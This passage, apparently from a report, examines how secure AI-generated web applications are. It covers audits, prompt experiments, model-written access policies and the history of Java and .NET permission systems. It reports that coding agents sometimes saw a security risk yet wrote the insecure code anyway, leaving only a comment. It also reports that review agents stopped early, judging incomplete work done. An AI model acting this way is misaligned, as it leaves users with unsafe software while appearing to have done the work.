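Broken access control (339 flaws) and authentication failures (176) make up 515 of the 1,186 flaws, or 43.4%. They also account for 393, just over half, of the 780 flaws that Deng and colleagues rated critical or high.

Most authentication failures should disappear if the platform establishes who the user is before any generated code runs. Exceptions will include applications that accept messages from an outside payment service, which can't log in as an employee would.

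The access-control flaws are harder to judge. A platform that stores each person's claims separately can keep Ana out of Ben's, but it can't enforce a business rule like the $5,000 threshold unless somebody states it. The audit doesn't count business-rule flaws separately, so 43.4% is a rough upper limit on the share of flaws that a platform could remove in the two categories. If a third of the access-control flaws involved business rules, that share would fall to about 34%. The true proportion is probably modest, but this is a guess based on the median build time in the full collection, about eight days, which doesn't leave much time for elaborate approval procedures.

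Current platforms would differ in how close they get to the ceiling. Cloudflare's enterprise design leaves access to individual records to the generated code, so it would remove most of the 176 authentication failures but only those access-control flaws that depend on letting outsiders in. That helps an internal expense tool more than the public sites in this audit, where an attacker can often create an account. Lovable's row-level security controls access to individual records, but the model usually writes the policies. Deng and colleagues found flaws in a similarly high proportion of Lovable and Claude Code projects. The policies didn't make the Lovable applications safe overall, but the comparison covers every kind of flaw, so it doesn't measure how well the policies themselves work.

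### Injection, secrets, settings and libraries

Injection means that text from a user runs as code. A platform can reduce what an attacker gains from such a flaw, though it doesn't stop a model from writing one. Suppose the search box in the expense application inserts Ana's words directly into a database query, so that she can type a query asking for every claim. With row-level security, she still gets only the rows she is allowed to see, provided that her query can't change the identity it runs under. A binding alone protects only other applications' data. Deng and colleagues also found a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a server and take full control of it. On a well-isolated platform, the attacker would control only one application's sandbox.

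Nearly half of the injection flaws are in browser code, where a platform can do less. If Ben hides a script in the description of a claim and his manager opens it, the script runs in the manager's browser and can approve the claim. The platform receives a valid request from a logged-in manager. The bound E(P, u) ⊆ G(a, u) still holds, but *u* is now the manager. A gadget's frame would keep the script from reaching other applications, but the script could still reach this claim.

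Of the 112 cryptographic failures, 52 were critical, the highest proportion of any category, and 28 of those were in configuration files. The audit doesn't include a count of how many of the 112 were exposed keys. An outbound worker like Cloudflare's can prevent exposed keys, as long as the author gives the key to the platform and doesn't paste it into the chat with the agent. With a platform login, the application also has no passwords to store badly. But the platform can't detect when an application encrypts its own data with a broken method.

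Misconfiguration includes 69 flaws in server code, 20 in configuration and 19 in browser code. The program in front of all the applications can fix some of these everywhere at once by adding missing security headers to every response or blocking requests from unknown websites. But the platform also has settings, such as `globalOutbound`, and an error in one of them can affect every application. A platform moves responsibility for this part of security from many authors to one operator, who is more likely to understand the settings.

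Deng and colleagues included exposed secrets and default passwords in the supply-chain category, along with faulty libraries, and 63 of the category's 73 flaws were in configuration. A platform can manage the secrets for the application. A vulnerable library stays in the application, but bindings and egress control limit what an attacker can reach through it. A platform also cannot stop people from publishing a database backup they have downloaded.

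A platform may also reduce the number of libraries an application needs. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* counted 6,721 scanner findings in its 400 generated applications, of which 1,471 concerned vulnerable or outdated components. Nobody confirmed that any of them were exploitable. Adding security requirements to the prompt roughly doubled the number of libraries the applications declared, and the agents often added login and session software to applications with no users. An application can do without that software if the platform handles login.

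The remaining 179 flaws involve logging, insecure design, error handling and data integrity. A platform can keep its own access logs, which would help with some of the 64 logging flaws, but it can't fix an insecure design.

### Limits of the sample

The audit covers only public GitHub projects with at least ten commits, so it leaves out, for example, an expense tool that an office manager builds in Lovable without publishing the code. It's hard to say whether the excluded applications are better or worse. The audit also covers only two tools, although the rankings of categories and causes were similar for both (correlations of 0.73 and 0.86). Claude Code audited code that it had written, and a model may overlook the same mistakes that it makes. The Copilot audits and the outside reviewers reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

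The audit can't show that AI writes worse code than people do, because it has no comparison group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of applications and print OWASP's figure of 3.74% alongside, but they warn against comparing their numbers directly with OWASP's, which come from a different scope and different detection methods. Four AI audits and two experts per application would probably find many more flaws in ordinary software too.

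Two other studies compare AI-written with human-written code, though neither covers whole deployed applications. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that programmers had agreed to share. They ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns, before and after each commit. Commits in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code introduced 0.47 Semgrep findings per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 where people and agents both wrote code and 0.12 where people wrote all of it.

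The difference is large, but the rate for human-only commits may be misleadingly low. The rate for all commits was 0.13, which is possible only if the vibe-coded ones contributed a few percent of the lines, even though they made up 41% of sessions. The human-only commits must then have been enormous, and some may have consisted of copied libraries or generated data, which would lower the rate per line. About 16% of the sessions also came from a single project. And a pattern search is poorly suited to finding access-control flaws, because it can't detect that a function should have compared the claim's owner with the logged-in user.

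*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences between AI-written code and older human code of similar length from the same project. It identified AI-written code by comments in which programmers credited a tool. Security differences varied by programming language. Programmers who leave such comments have probably looked at the code, and Mao and colleagues attribute the small differences to careful use. This fits the *SWE-chat* result that jointly written code was nearly as clean as human code, and both studies suggest that the danger comes mainly from code that nobody reads.

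The lack of a comparison group of human-written applications matters less than it may seem for choosing a platform, because requiring a login before every request is just as useful when a person, rather than an AI, forgot to check for one.

### Other audits from 2026

Other audits look at live sites from the outside. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports an automated scan of sites that use Supabase. The company sells security products, and the 98% figure is nearly meaningless because all 1,046 sites with at least one finding lacked a header called Permissions-Policy, which the scan itself rates as low severity. The scan also reports critical or high-severity findings on 29% of sites, but it flagged almost all of these for exposing a Supabase key that, as Symbiotic Security explains, is public by design. One of the search methods also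 picked up any site that used Supabase, whatever tool had built it.

Reportedly, 172 sites (16%) let anyone delete records without logging in. This too may be an overcount. According to its description, the scanner modified no data, so it must have relied on the server's response, and PostgreSQL reports success for a delete even when a row policy hides every row, so nothing is deleted. The 39 sites where anyone could read whole tables are stronger evidence of missing or faulty row policies. The exposed tables included payments and private messages.

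This is under 4% of the sites, compared with the 64% that had access-control flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from the difference in methods. A scanner without an account can find only data that is open to the entire internet, so it would miss a flaw that lets Ana, once logged in, open Ben's claim.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, but its report gives little detail about how Red Access searched or decided what was sensitive. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses to check, and Base44 said the owners of two of the applications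 had made them public on purpose.

All three audits found private data open to people who shouldn't have it. In the Red Access cases, the generated code may have contained no mistake. Some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting, so the platform's default could expose a hospital's patient complaints just as a missing access check could.

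## Experiments on AI models writing checks and access rules

The audits record mistakes that AI has already made, but they don't show whether a better model, a careful prompt or an automated review could make the generated checks reliable enough to stay in the application. Improving the code in this way is the main alternative to platform enforcement, and several experiments from 2026 test parts of the idea.

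### Replaying 70 flaws

After their audit, Deng and colleagues tested what would have prevented the flaws. They picked 70 of the 1,186 flaws, covering every cause except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state just before the mistake and asked an agent for the same feature again, without hinting at the security problem. They checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

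The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, running in an ordinary coding agent with the kind of short prompt a non-expert would write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing from the baseline. With three repeats, there were 210 runs per configuration and 1,680 in total.

| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
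| Prompt says the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

Adding a few words about production to the prompt cut the flaw's rate by more than half. This result best supports the view that platforms are unnecessary, though a platform could also easily add those words to every prompt. The flaw still appeared in one run out of nine. Because each configuration changed only one factor, the experiment can't show whether the production prompt and the security instructions would work better together.

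Switching from the weakest model to the middle one helped a lot, but switching from the middle one to the strongest brought no further improvement. The detailed prompt made the results much worse. After reading the agents' logs, Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent given precise technical instructions follows them literally and uses less of its own judgement. If so, vibe coders who try to sound like professionals may get less secure software.

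The most persistent flaws were those the agent introduced while fixing something else, such as the second login from the audit. They recurred in 48% of baseline runs and in 26% of runs with either of the two best configurations. This supports keeping a platform's rules where the agent can't edit them.

In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw (20.7%), the agent recognised the risk but still wrote the insecure code, often leaving a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A programmer might act on the comment, but an office manager who never opens the code won't see it.

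All 70 tasks were places where an AI had already introduced a flaw, which makes them harder than average. These percentages therefore don't measure how often AI-written code is insecure in general. But the researchers counted only the original flaw in each task, so the percentages leave out any new ones.

### Asking for security in the prompt

In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) tested a longer security prompt on whole applications. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built six small programs, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. It built each one twice from the same specification, but for the second version Andročec added a general list of security requirements. One requirement was to authorize access to each resource per user and to deny by default. The list was the same for all six programs and contained no hints about their particular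 weak points.

Andročec then examined all twelve programs with code scanners, attacks on the running software and manual tests, and confirmed 75 findings. The plain versions had 51, including all 13 of critical or high severity, and the security-aware versions had 24.

The difference is large, and it favoured the security-aware version in all six pairs, which would happen about once in 64 times if the prompt had no effect. Nearly two thirds of the findings were configuration problems. Many of these came from container settings that Andročec kept identical in both versions, so they raise both totals equally and don't explain the gap. Still, Claude Code built each version only once, and one person rated every finding.

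Each program also came from a single prompt, with no later changes. Real applications grow, and 110 flaws in the audit arose because an agent added a protection in one place and missed another. A program that nobody has changed can't have that kind of flaw, which may partly explain why the security prompt looks so much better here than in the replays.

Both critical flaws were secrets that the model had written into the code. The task-management program used its secret to sign login tokens, so anyone who knew the secret could log in as any user. Only manual testing showed that this attack worked. If a platform had handled login, the program would have had no tokens to sign.

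### Twenty correct routes

One unsafe route can make a whole application unsafe, so a small error rate per check can add up. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) reports error rates from a small trial in which the models already knew the rule. They wrote database queries for users whose roles allowed them only certain rows, such as those of one department. The violation rate was 2.15% for GPT-5, 2.82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% for the older DeepSeek-Coder. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrongly refused between 9% and 10% of the time. Newer models may well do better on both measures.

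Suppose the expense application has 20 routes, and the model gets the check on each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A third of such applications would have at least one route with a faulty check. With 100 routes, only 13% would have no faulty checks. To get all 20 routes right in 95% of applications, the model would need to get each route right 99.7% of the time.

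Errors in real code are unlikely to be independent. If the model gets the ownership rule for claims wrong on one route, it will probably get it wrong on every route that shows claims. In the extreme case, where each application has either all 20 routes right or all 20 wrong, 98% of applications are entirely correct and 2% are open on every route. In a milder case, if the model gets ownership wrong throughout 1% of applications and its remaining errors are independent, about 81% of applications are entirely correct. All of these cases average 0.4 faulty routes per application, but correlation concentrates the faults in fewer applications.

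The replays suggest that the correlation is strong. If every run within a configuration had had the same independent chance of failing, about 54% of the sets of three identical runs would have given mixed results, but only 22% did. Half of the 70 flaws also recurred under at least three configurations. Some tasks evidently lead models to repeat the same mistake.

So the 67% figure is probably too pessimistic for a single application. But correlated errors make reviews less reliable, because a model that misread the ownership rule while writing the code may misread it again while checking. They also increase the risk for a platform that hosts thousands of applications written by the same model, because an attacker who finds a mistake in one can try it on all the others.

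A row policy deliberately makes the errors on the 20 routes perfectly correlated, because one statement governs every ordinary query on the claims table. If the model gets that statement right with probability 0.98, 98% of applications are safe from this mistake instead of 67%. An error in the policy affects all 20 routes, but a reviewer has only one statement to read.

This is arithmetic, not an experiment. All eight configurations in the replays left the checks in the application, as did both of Andročec's prompts. A direct test would have the same model build the same applications with and without platform-held checks, then attack both versions. It seems no one has published such a comparison.

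### When the model writes the rule

The advantage of a single rule disappears if models are bad at writing it. Most experiments on this use Cedar, a language for access rules. A Cedar policy contains `permit` and `forbid` rules, and allows a request if at least one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does. The language is simple enough for a solver to compare two policies over every possible request, so researchers can check a policy completely instead of testing it on a few examples.

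In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 to write Cedar policies from 375 written requirements. These were the newest models in any of these experiments, and each had one attempt per requirement and no feedback. 98% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 100% of Claude Opus 5's were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% and 30.7% were fully correct.

One of the requirements shows how this happens. Finance managers may make payments only in business hours, and the invoice must have approval unless the request comes from the corporate network. In simplified form, a natural way to write this is:

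```
permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager",
        action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager",
        action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { context.corporateNetwork };
```

The exception for the corporate network should waive only the requirement for an approved invoice. Written as a separate rule, it also waives the business-hours restriction, so a manager in the office can issue payments at midnight. A correct policy has one rule with the condition `businessHours && (approved || corporateNetwork)`. The faulty version is valid, reads well and would pass any test run during business hours.

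Models did much better in other tests. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, GPT-5.5 satisfied all the checks on 85 of 100 tasks in one attempt. On another set of 200 requirements, the smaller GPT-6-Luna wrote a policy exactly equivalent to the reference in 66% of cases. The requirements in *RAISE* combine approvals, thresholds, overrides and time limits, which probably explains much of the difference. They are more like the company's approval rules for expenses than the rule that employees see their own claims.

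In a test on real software, too, AI-written policies were less accurate when requests depended on more conditions. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote for 228 GitHub projects from the projects' code, comments and documentation. Different models wrote the test requests and expected answers. For projects using OpenFGA, a language based on relationships such as ownership, the policies gave the expected answer 98–99.6% of the time, and most requests depended on at most one condition. For Cedar and Rego, more than a third of requests depended on six or more conditions. Policies gave the expected answer 82–86.5% of the time in Cedar and 76–80% in Rego, which is a more general language.

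These figures depend on tests that models wrote from the same files as the policies. Human reviewers judged 91.5–96.9% of a sample of the tests correct, but the tests can still miss an important change. In one photo-sharing application, the developers had given a single named user access to an album. The generated policy opened the album to every logged-in user, which may have been harmless because the album's name contained the word "Public", but the policy still passed every test in both sets.

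The method would also be risky for a vibe-coded application because it has the model trust the code when code and documentation disagree. If the expense application's export function lacks an ownership check, a policy written from that code may omit the check too. The policy has to reflect what the company wants, and the code is poor evidence of that.

### Checking the rule before it takes effect

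A solver can help the model turn the requirement into a correct policy. AutoCedar, built by Vatsa and colleagues, first has a model break the requirement into small conditions, which a person or another model approves. It uses these conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. The model then writes a policy, and the solver looks for a request that the policy wrongly allows or refuses. If the solver finds one, AutoCedar gives it to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, and the model tries again.

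With this procedure, GPT-6-Luna's share of correct policies rose from 66% to 89%. Of the 22 remaining cases, three runs didn't finish and 19 produced a wrong policy that passed every check. In all 19, the mistake was in the calculated limits, which the solver enforced as given. Seventeen of these policies allowed something they should have refused.

The scores in *RAISE* also rely on limits from AutoCedar, so some policies marked wrong may have been right. But if AutoCedar's limits are wrong about as often as in these 200 cases, roughly one time in ten, those errors are far too rare to account for a failure rate of two in three.

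Concrete feedback seems to help more than a chance to retry. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write Cedar policies. Its success rate rose from 43% to 64% when it saw the checks it had failed and examples of requests it had handled wrongly. Retrying when told only that it had failed added two points. After further training on about a thousand cases from one invented organization with a fixed set of actions, the model solved 243 of 256 new combinations of that organization's rules. This is encouraging for platforms that serve a narrow kind of application, although about one policy in twenty was still wrong.

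Row-level security is harder to check this way, because a policy can call arbitrary database functions. *Are Supabase docs agent-friendly?* (Limonczenko and Richers, 2026) also points out that a wrong policy exposes data without producing an error message. Users complain when a page is empty but not when a policy shows too much, so repeated corrections are likely to push the rules towards too much access.

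Websites have already leaked data through incorrect row-level security policies. Limonczenko and Richers tested agents that followed Supabase's guide to row-level security and found that the agents received risky default access to the database. They rewrote the guide until the test passed. Supabase (2026) also published a set of tests for coding agents, including one that asks them to repair a broken row policy. A database provider can fix its instructions once for everyone, but safer defaults would also protect people whose agents never read the instructions.

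### Finding missing checks afterwards

A review could catch access checks that the prompt didn't request and the model didn't add. Ordinary code scanners are little help here because whether a check is missing depends on who is supposed to have access. A function that returns any invoice by its number is a serious flaw in an accounting system but correct in an application where everyone shares the invoices.

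Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, built a tool that tries to infer the intended rule from the rest of the code. AI agents first map every route in the application. For each route, an agent then lists the guarantees the route should provide, looks for the code that enforces them, and tries to describe a request that would break one. If it succeeds, the tool reports the route.

ABSENTIA found 19 of 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications. For 17 of those 19, it stopped reporting the flaw once the developers had fixed it, which is good evidence that it had identified the actual problem. The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings. An agent using the same model without ABSENTIA's map found three, and usually stopped early because it judged the task complete. Asking an agent to "check the security"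 of a large application is therefore a weak form of review, even when the model can recognise the flaw.

ABSENTIA found 19 flaws using MiniMax-2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and 22 when Claude Sonnet 5 read the same routes. The gain is modest, and results also vary between runs of the same setup. On the eight smallest applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws, but only half of the flaws turned up in all five runs.

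The cost is tolerable for small applications. Duarte and colleagues paid a median of $44 per run, or about $0.20 a route, so the expense application's 20 routes might cost $4. After a code change, the tool can reuse its verdicts on the routes the change doesn't affect, a median of 37% of all routes.

Reading the results is a bigger obstacle. The tool produced an average of 77 reports per application. An AI verifier confirmed about half of a sample, and a human expert confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. Unlike a security team, an office manager can't sort through such a list and would probably ask the agent to fix everything on it, including the reports that are wrong. Some of those fixes would lock people out of data they need.

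Three of the 11 missed flaws were in routes that were not on the map, and the stronger model couldn't find those routes either. A login gateway or a row policy applies to a route whether or not anyone knows it exists.

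## The record of Java and .NET permission systems

Long before vibe coding, the designers of Java and .NET moved some checks out of application code and into the runtime, the program that executes that code. The checks that protect memory worked so well that most programmers rarely think about them. Other checks enforced permissions for untrusted code, and Java included them from its first release until its maintainers disabled them in 2025.

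### Memory safety

In C, a program can write almost anywhere in its own memory. Suppose the expense application keeps approvals in an array with ten places, and a loop writes an eleventh. The program overwrites whatever is next to the array, and an attacker who controls the extra data may be able to take over the program. C programmers have to prevent this in every loop they write.

Java and .NET do it for them. A Java compiler turns the program into bytecode, an intermediate form that the runtime executes under three kinds of control:

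- Before the bytecode runs, a verifier checks that it follows the rules of the language.
- While it runs, the runtime compares every array access with the array's length.
- A garbage collector frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it, so the program can't keep using memory that now holds something else.

These controls support type safety, which *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) calls the foundation of Java's security. A program cannot turn a number into a pointer, so it can reach an object only through a reference it has received. A module can therefore keep its variables private, give other code a few functions to call, and put access checks in those functions.

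This guarantee, like the central claim for AI platforms, is meant to hold for every program P that the runtime executes, and the programmer doesn't have to configure anything. But memory safety doesn't control who may see which claim, so a Java function that sends Ben's claim to Ana can still be memory-safe.

### Untrusted code in the same process

Java's designers also wanted people to run programs from strangers. Web pages could contain applets, small Java programs that the visitor's browser downloaded and ran. An applet ran in the same process as Java's own library, which could open files and network connections. Before doing either, the library called a component, the Security Manager, that allowed the operation for local programs and blocked it for applets. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal that began the Security Manager's removal, explains that these checks were feasible because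 Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code.

The library grew quickly. Java 1.1 added database connections and calls to remote programs, and let applets with a trusted digital signature do whatever local code could do. Local code could now reach so much that the designers no longer wanted to trust all of it. In Java 1.2, they made all application code untrusted by default and let users grant specific permissions to specific code. The Security Manager was now supposed to contain accidental flaws in ordinary applications as well as malicious applets, which is much the same purpose that AI platforms have.

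### Stack inspection

Suppose the company runs its expense application on a Java server and adds a plug-in from another firm that reads receipts. According to Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture*, Java controls the plug-in as follows:

1. The runtime records the plug-in's code source, which is the address it was loaded from and any signatures on it.
2. A policy file lists the permissions for each code source. The runtime uses it to assign the plug-in to a protection domain, a group of classes with the same permissions. Java's own library forms one system domain with all permissions.
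3. When code tries to open a file, the library checks the stack, the list of functions that have called one another and not yet finished. It starts with the newest caller and works back to the oldest.
4. If it finds a caller whose domain lacks the permission, it refuses.

The policy for the plug-in might be:

```
grant codeBase "file:/expenses/plugins/-" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/receipts/*", "read";
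};
```

Writing `/receipts/` instead of `/receipts/*` would let the plug-in list the receipts but not open them. Writing `/receipts/-` would let it open the files in every subdirectory as well.

The check covers every caller because the library has all permissions. If the check covered only the most recent caller, the plug-in could read the payroll file by calling a library function that reads it.

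Applied strictly, however, this rule would break harmless functions. Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, the proposal that disabled the Security Manager, give the example of a program that asks for the current local time. The library has to read its time-zone database, a file that the program may not read. So the library makes the call through a function named `doPrivileged`, which marks the library as taking responsibility for the access. The check stops when it reaches a caller with this mark:

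| Callers, newest first | May read the time-zone file? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Library code that opens the file | Yes | Continue |
| Library code that loads time zones, marked privileged | Yes | Stop and allow |
| Library function that returns the time | Yes | Not reached |
| Plug-in | No | Not reached |

If the plug-in tries to open the payroll file itself, no caller has the mark. The check continues to the plug-in and refuses.

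In general, number the callers from 1 (the oldest) to m (the newest), and let Pᵢ be the permissions of caller i's domain. Let k be the newest caller marked as privileged, or 1 if there is none. The runtime allows an operation that needs permission p only if

p ∈ Pₖ ∩ Pₖ₊₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₘ.

If no caller has the mark, the runtime also checks the permissions that applied when the current thread was created. Otherwise the plug-in could start a new thread, which starts with an empty stack, and have trusted code act there without the plug-in among its callers.

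A privileged call is safe only if the untrusted caller cannot control what it does. If the time-zone function accepted a file name from the plug-in and opened that file with its own permissions, the plug-in could get it to open the payroll file. Security engineers call such a function a confused deputy because the caller tricks it into using authority the caller lacks.

Stack inspection also misses code that has already finished. Fournet and Gordon (2002), in *Stack Inspection*, describe a trusted function that asks an untrusted one for the name of a file to display. The untrusted function returns the name of a secret file and leaves the stack. The trusted function then opens the file, and the check succeeds because only trusted callers remain. Capabilities would prevent this, because the untrusted function would have to return a reference to the file, which it doesn't have. Several vendors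 built capability systems for Java, according to Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, but the major vendors chose stack inspection.

Even when stack inspection worked, it protected files and connections but not expense claims. Oracle's document leaves concepts such as bank accounts and withdrawals to application developers, since the runtime can hardly define them in advance. The $5,000 rule would therefore have stayed in application code here too.

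### Code Access Security in .NET

Microsoft built a similar system for .NET, called Code Access Security. According to InfoQ (2020), it was responding to a problem in web hosting, where many applications ran inside one copy of its web server, IIS. Each application had its own "application domain", a partition within the process, but breaking out of one wasn't hard, and Code Access Security was meant to limit the damage. Microsoft labelled dangerous functions by risk, and the host ran each application at a trust level that was supposed to confine it to a sandbox. The runtime inspected the stack much as Java's did.

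.NET's Code Access Security is the closest precedent for a company that hosts AI-written applications, and it worked badly. InfoQ reports that it was hard to implement correctly and that malicious applications had numerous ways around it. Microsoft's *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration* now warns against relying on it as a security boundary, especially for code of unknown origin, although handling such code was a large part of its purpose.

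### How attackers escaped from Java's sandbox

Java's failures are better documented. For *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). They discarded those that didn't run and merged duplicates, which left 61. Fifty-six of these bypassed the sandbox completely. Fraunhofer IEM, one of the institutes involved in the study, says Java was cyber criminals' number one route of attack in 2013 and 2014.

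Two flaws from 2012 and 2013 show how the escapes worked. In CVE-2013-0431, a public function in the part of the Java library that manages running programs loaded any class by name, including classes that applets were not supposed to use. The function lacked a check, as did the export button in the expense application.

Java's `Class.forName` function loads any class that its immediate caller may use. In CVE-2012-5088, an applet could call it through the library function `invokeWithArguments`. `Class.forName` then treated the library as its caller and gave the applet a restricted class.

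Access to a restricted class often made the rest of the attack easy. In 22 of the exploits, the attacker used a restricted class to create a new class with full permissions. Such a class can disable the Security Manager by setting one private variable to `null`. The library's checks first test whether a Security Manager exists, and they allow everything if there is none.

In both cases, the applet made valid calls to trusted code that did more than it should have, so the attacker didn't need to break memory safety. Of the 61 exploits, 31 loaded classes that should have been out of reach, and only nine were in the group that includes type confusion, in which the runtime mistakes one kind of object for another. The counts show that the weak points were mostly in the trusted library, but they don't show how often criminals used each method, because 52 of the original 87 exploits came from one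 security research company.

Fewer exploits abused explicit uses of privilege than hidden ones. Only four abused library code that had deliberately raised its permissions, whereas more than 20 relied on functions like `Class.forName`, which automatically give trusted callers extra rights. A platform runs a similar risk if an internal service trusts every request from another internal machine.

Patches often fixed one flaw but not its cause, so attackers could get their exploits working again by using a similar flaw elsewhere. Java's list of restricted packages grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a later version of Java 8. Such a list is a weak defence in a growing library, because someone has to notice each new danger and add it.

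### Why few applications used the permissions

Browsers applied the sandbox to applets automatically, but on servers the Security Manager was off unless somebody enabled it. Anyone who enabled it had to list every permission that the application and its libraries needed, and an operation failed if its permission was missing. OpenJDK gives the example of a developer who only wants to restrict which directory the program can read. Java had no way to express "allow everything except reading other files", so the developer also had to list every permission for writing files, opening connections and so on.

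The list of required permissions also became outdated. It depended on the internal workings of the application and its libraries, so an update to any of them could change it, according to *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021), a post on Inside Java, the website of Oracle's Java team. If a library didn't use `doPrivileged`, the application also needed all of the library's permissions.

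Many developers granted their programs `AllPermission`, which allows everything, because that was the easiest way to get them working. Mullan and Buckley report that only a tiny number of applications ever enabled the Security Manager, and that most of those granted all permissions to their code.

To serve this small group, Java's maintainers had to keep permission checks correct in over 1,000 methods, and about 1,200 other methods had to raise their own privileges. The Security Manager was also designed to stop malicious code, but by 2020 most attacks used malicious data instead, such as a crafted document that tricks a trusted program. OpenJDK says the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of flaw on an industry list from that year.

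In 2018, Oracle dropped the browser plug-in that ran applets. OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, in 2021, and permanently disabled it in Java 24, in 2025. Java now won't start if someone tries to enable the Security Manager. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, virtual machines and operating-system controls, which restrict the whole application from outside.

.NET has also moved away from its permission system, Code Access Security. According to Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003*, the system remains only in the old .NET Framework, where it gets no security fixes, and most of its functions have been obsolete since .NET 5. Newer versions of .NET lack the partitions that once separated applications in IIS.

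The withdrawal of the Security Manager had drawbacks. Firmstone, in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, defended it as a way to give code only the access it needs. On OpenJDK's mailing list, a developer named Lothar Kimmeringer objected that operating-system controls would tie an application to one operating system, when it had been written in Java so that it could run on any. Bateman (2024) replied in *New candidate JEP*, recommending a tool that rewrites certain calls as the program loads. Such a tool can stop a plug-in from accidentally shutting down the server, but OpenJDK didn't offer it as a sandbox for hostile code.

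### Did runtime enforcement fail?

The record is evidence against putting hostile code next to a large, fully trusted library. A pessimist could go further and conclude that a runtime cannot contain code it doesn't trust. Oracle and Microsoft are among the most experienced software companies in the world, and Java's developers wrote about 4,000 tests for the Security Manager, yet both companies gave up. Java's maintainers now recommend a boundary outside the process.

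Memory safety is also enforced at runtime, and every Java and .NET program still relies on it. Defenders of runtime enforcement can argue that memory safety succeeded because it was universal and needed no configuration, while the permission systems failed because each application had to configure them and the trusted library was huge.

Java's permission system failed for different reasons on servers and in applets. On servers, the main obstacle was configuration. Browsers sandboxed applets by default, so applets needed no configuration, but attackers still escaped through mistakes in Java's library. An AI platform that automatically applies its limits to every application therefore solves only the server problem. To avoid the applet problem, it also has to keep the trusted code that an application can call small, or at least limit what each part of that code can do.

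The difference may exist because memory safety applies the same few rules to every program, so the runtime can enforce them in a few places. Permission checks had to be right in each of more than 1,000 methods, and new library functions kept adding more. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the parts of a runtime that provide memory safety are also large and have bugs.

### Similar features in AI platforms

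Cloudflare Access resembles memory safety in this respect, because its login covers every application on the domain. Platforms where every application starts with no access, or where each gadget has its own data, also resemble it. An egress filter is similar once the operator has set it up, because it allows the same destinations whichever function sends the request. The Inside Java post calls this kind of limit a "simple" sandbox and prefers it to Java's permissions, which depended on the path the program took to reach an operation.

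Row-level security is more like Java's permissions, because each application needs its own policies. The quickest way to fix a policy that is too strict is to change it to `USING (true)`, the database's equivalent of `AllPermission`. The database function that calculates the monthly average has wider access than Ana does, so it works like `doPrivileged` and is safe only if she can't control what it averages. If the model's code lets her choose which employees to include, she can request the average for Ben alone and learn what he claimed.

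Row policies still have a better chance of succeeding than Java's policy files did. A row policy such as "employees see their own claims" states a fact about the company, so it stays true when the model rewrites the application or updates a library. A Java policy described the inner workings of the software, which changed constantly. A language model can also draft a row policy in seconds, which removes much of the work that discouraged Java developers, although the Cedar experiments showed that the result still needs to be checked.

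More worryingly, Cloudflare OS's Gatekeepers resemble Java's library in being trusted code that grows with every service a company connects. But each Gatekeeper handles a single service, so a mistake in the GitHub Gatekeeper should not expose the payroll system. Oracle's document suggested a similar division for Java, in which the library's file code would have no network access and its network code no file access. It listed the idea under future directions, and Java kept a single system domain with every permission.

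Java could give a library fewer permissions than the application that used it, but most of these platforms don't attempt this. In the expense application, a malicious library can use the same database binding as the rest of the code. The Inside Java post questioned the value of this distinction, because an application's own code may be no safer than its libraries. That is probably even truer of AI-written code, because often no human reads it, while many people read the code of popular libraries. This argument offers little reassurance, however, if someone has deliberately put malicious code in a library.

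## The record of serverless and shared cloud platforms

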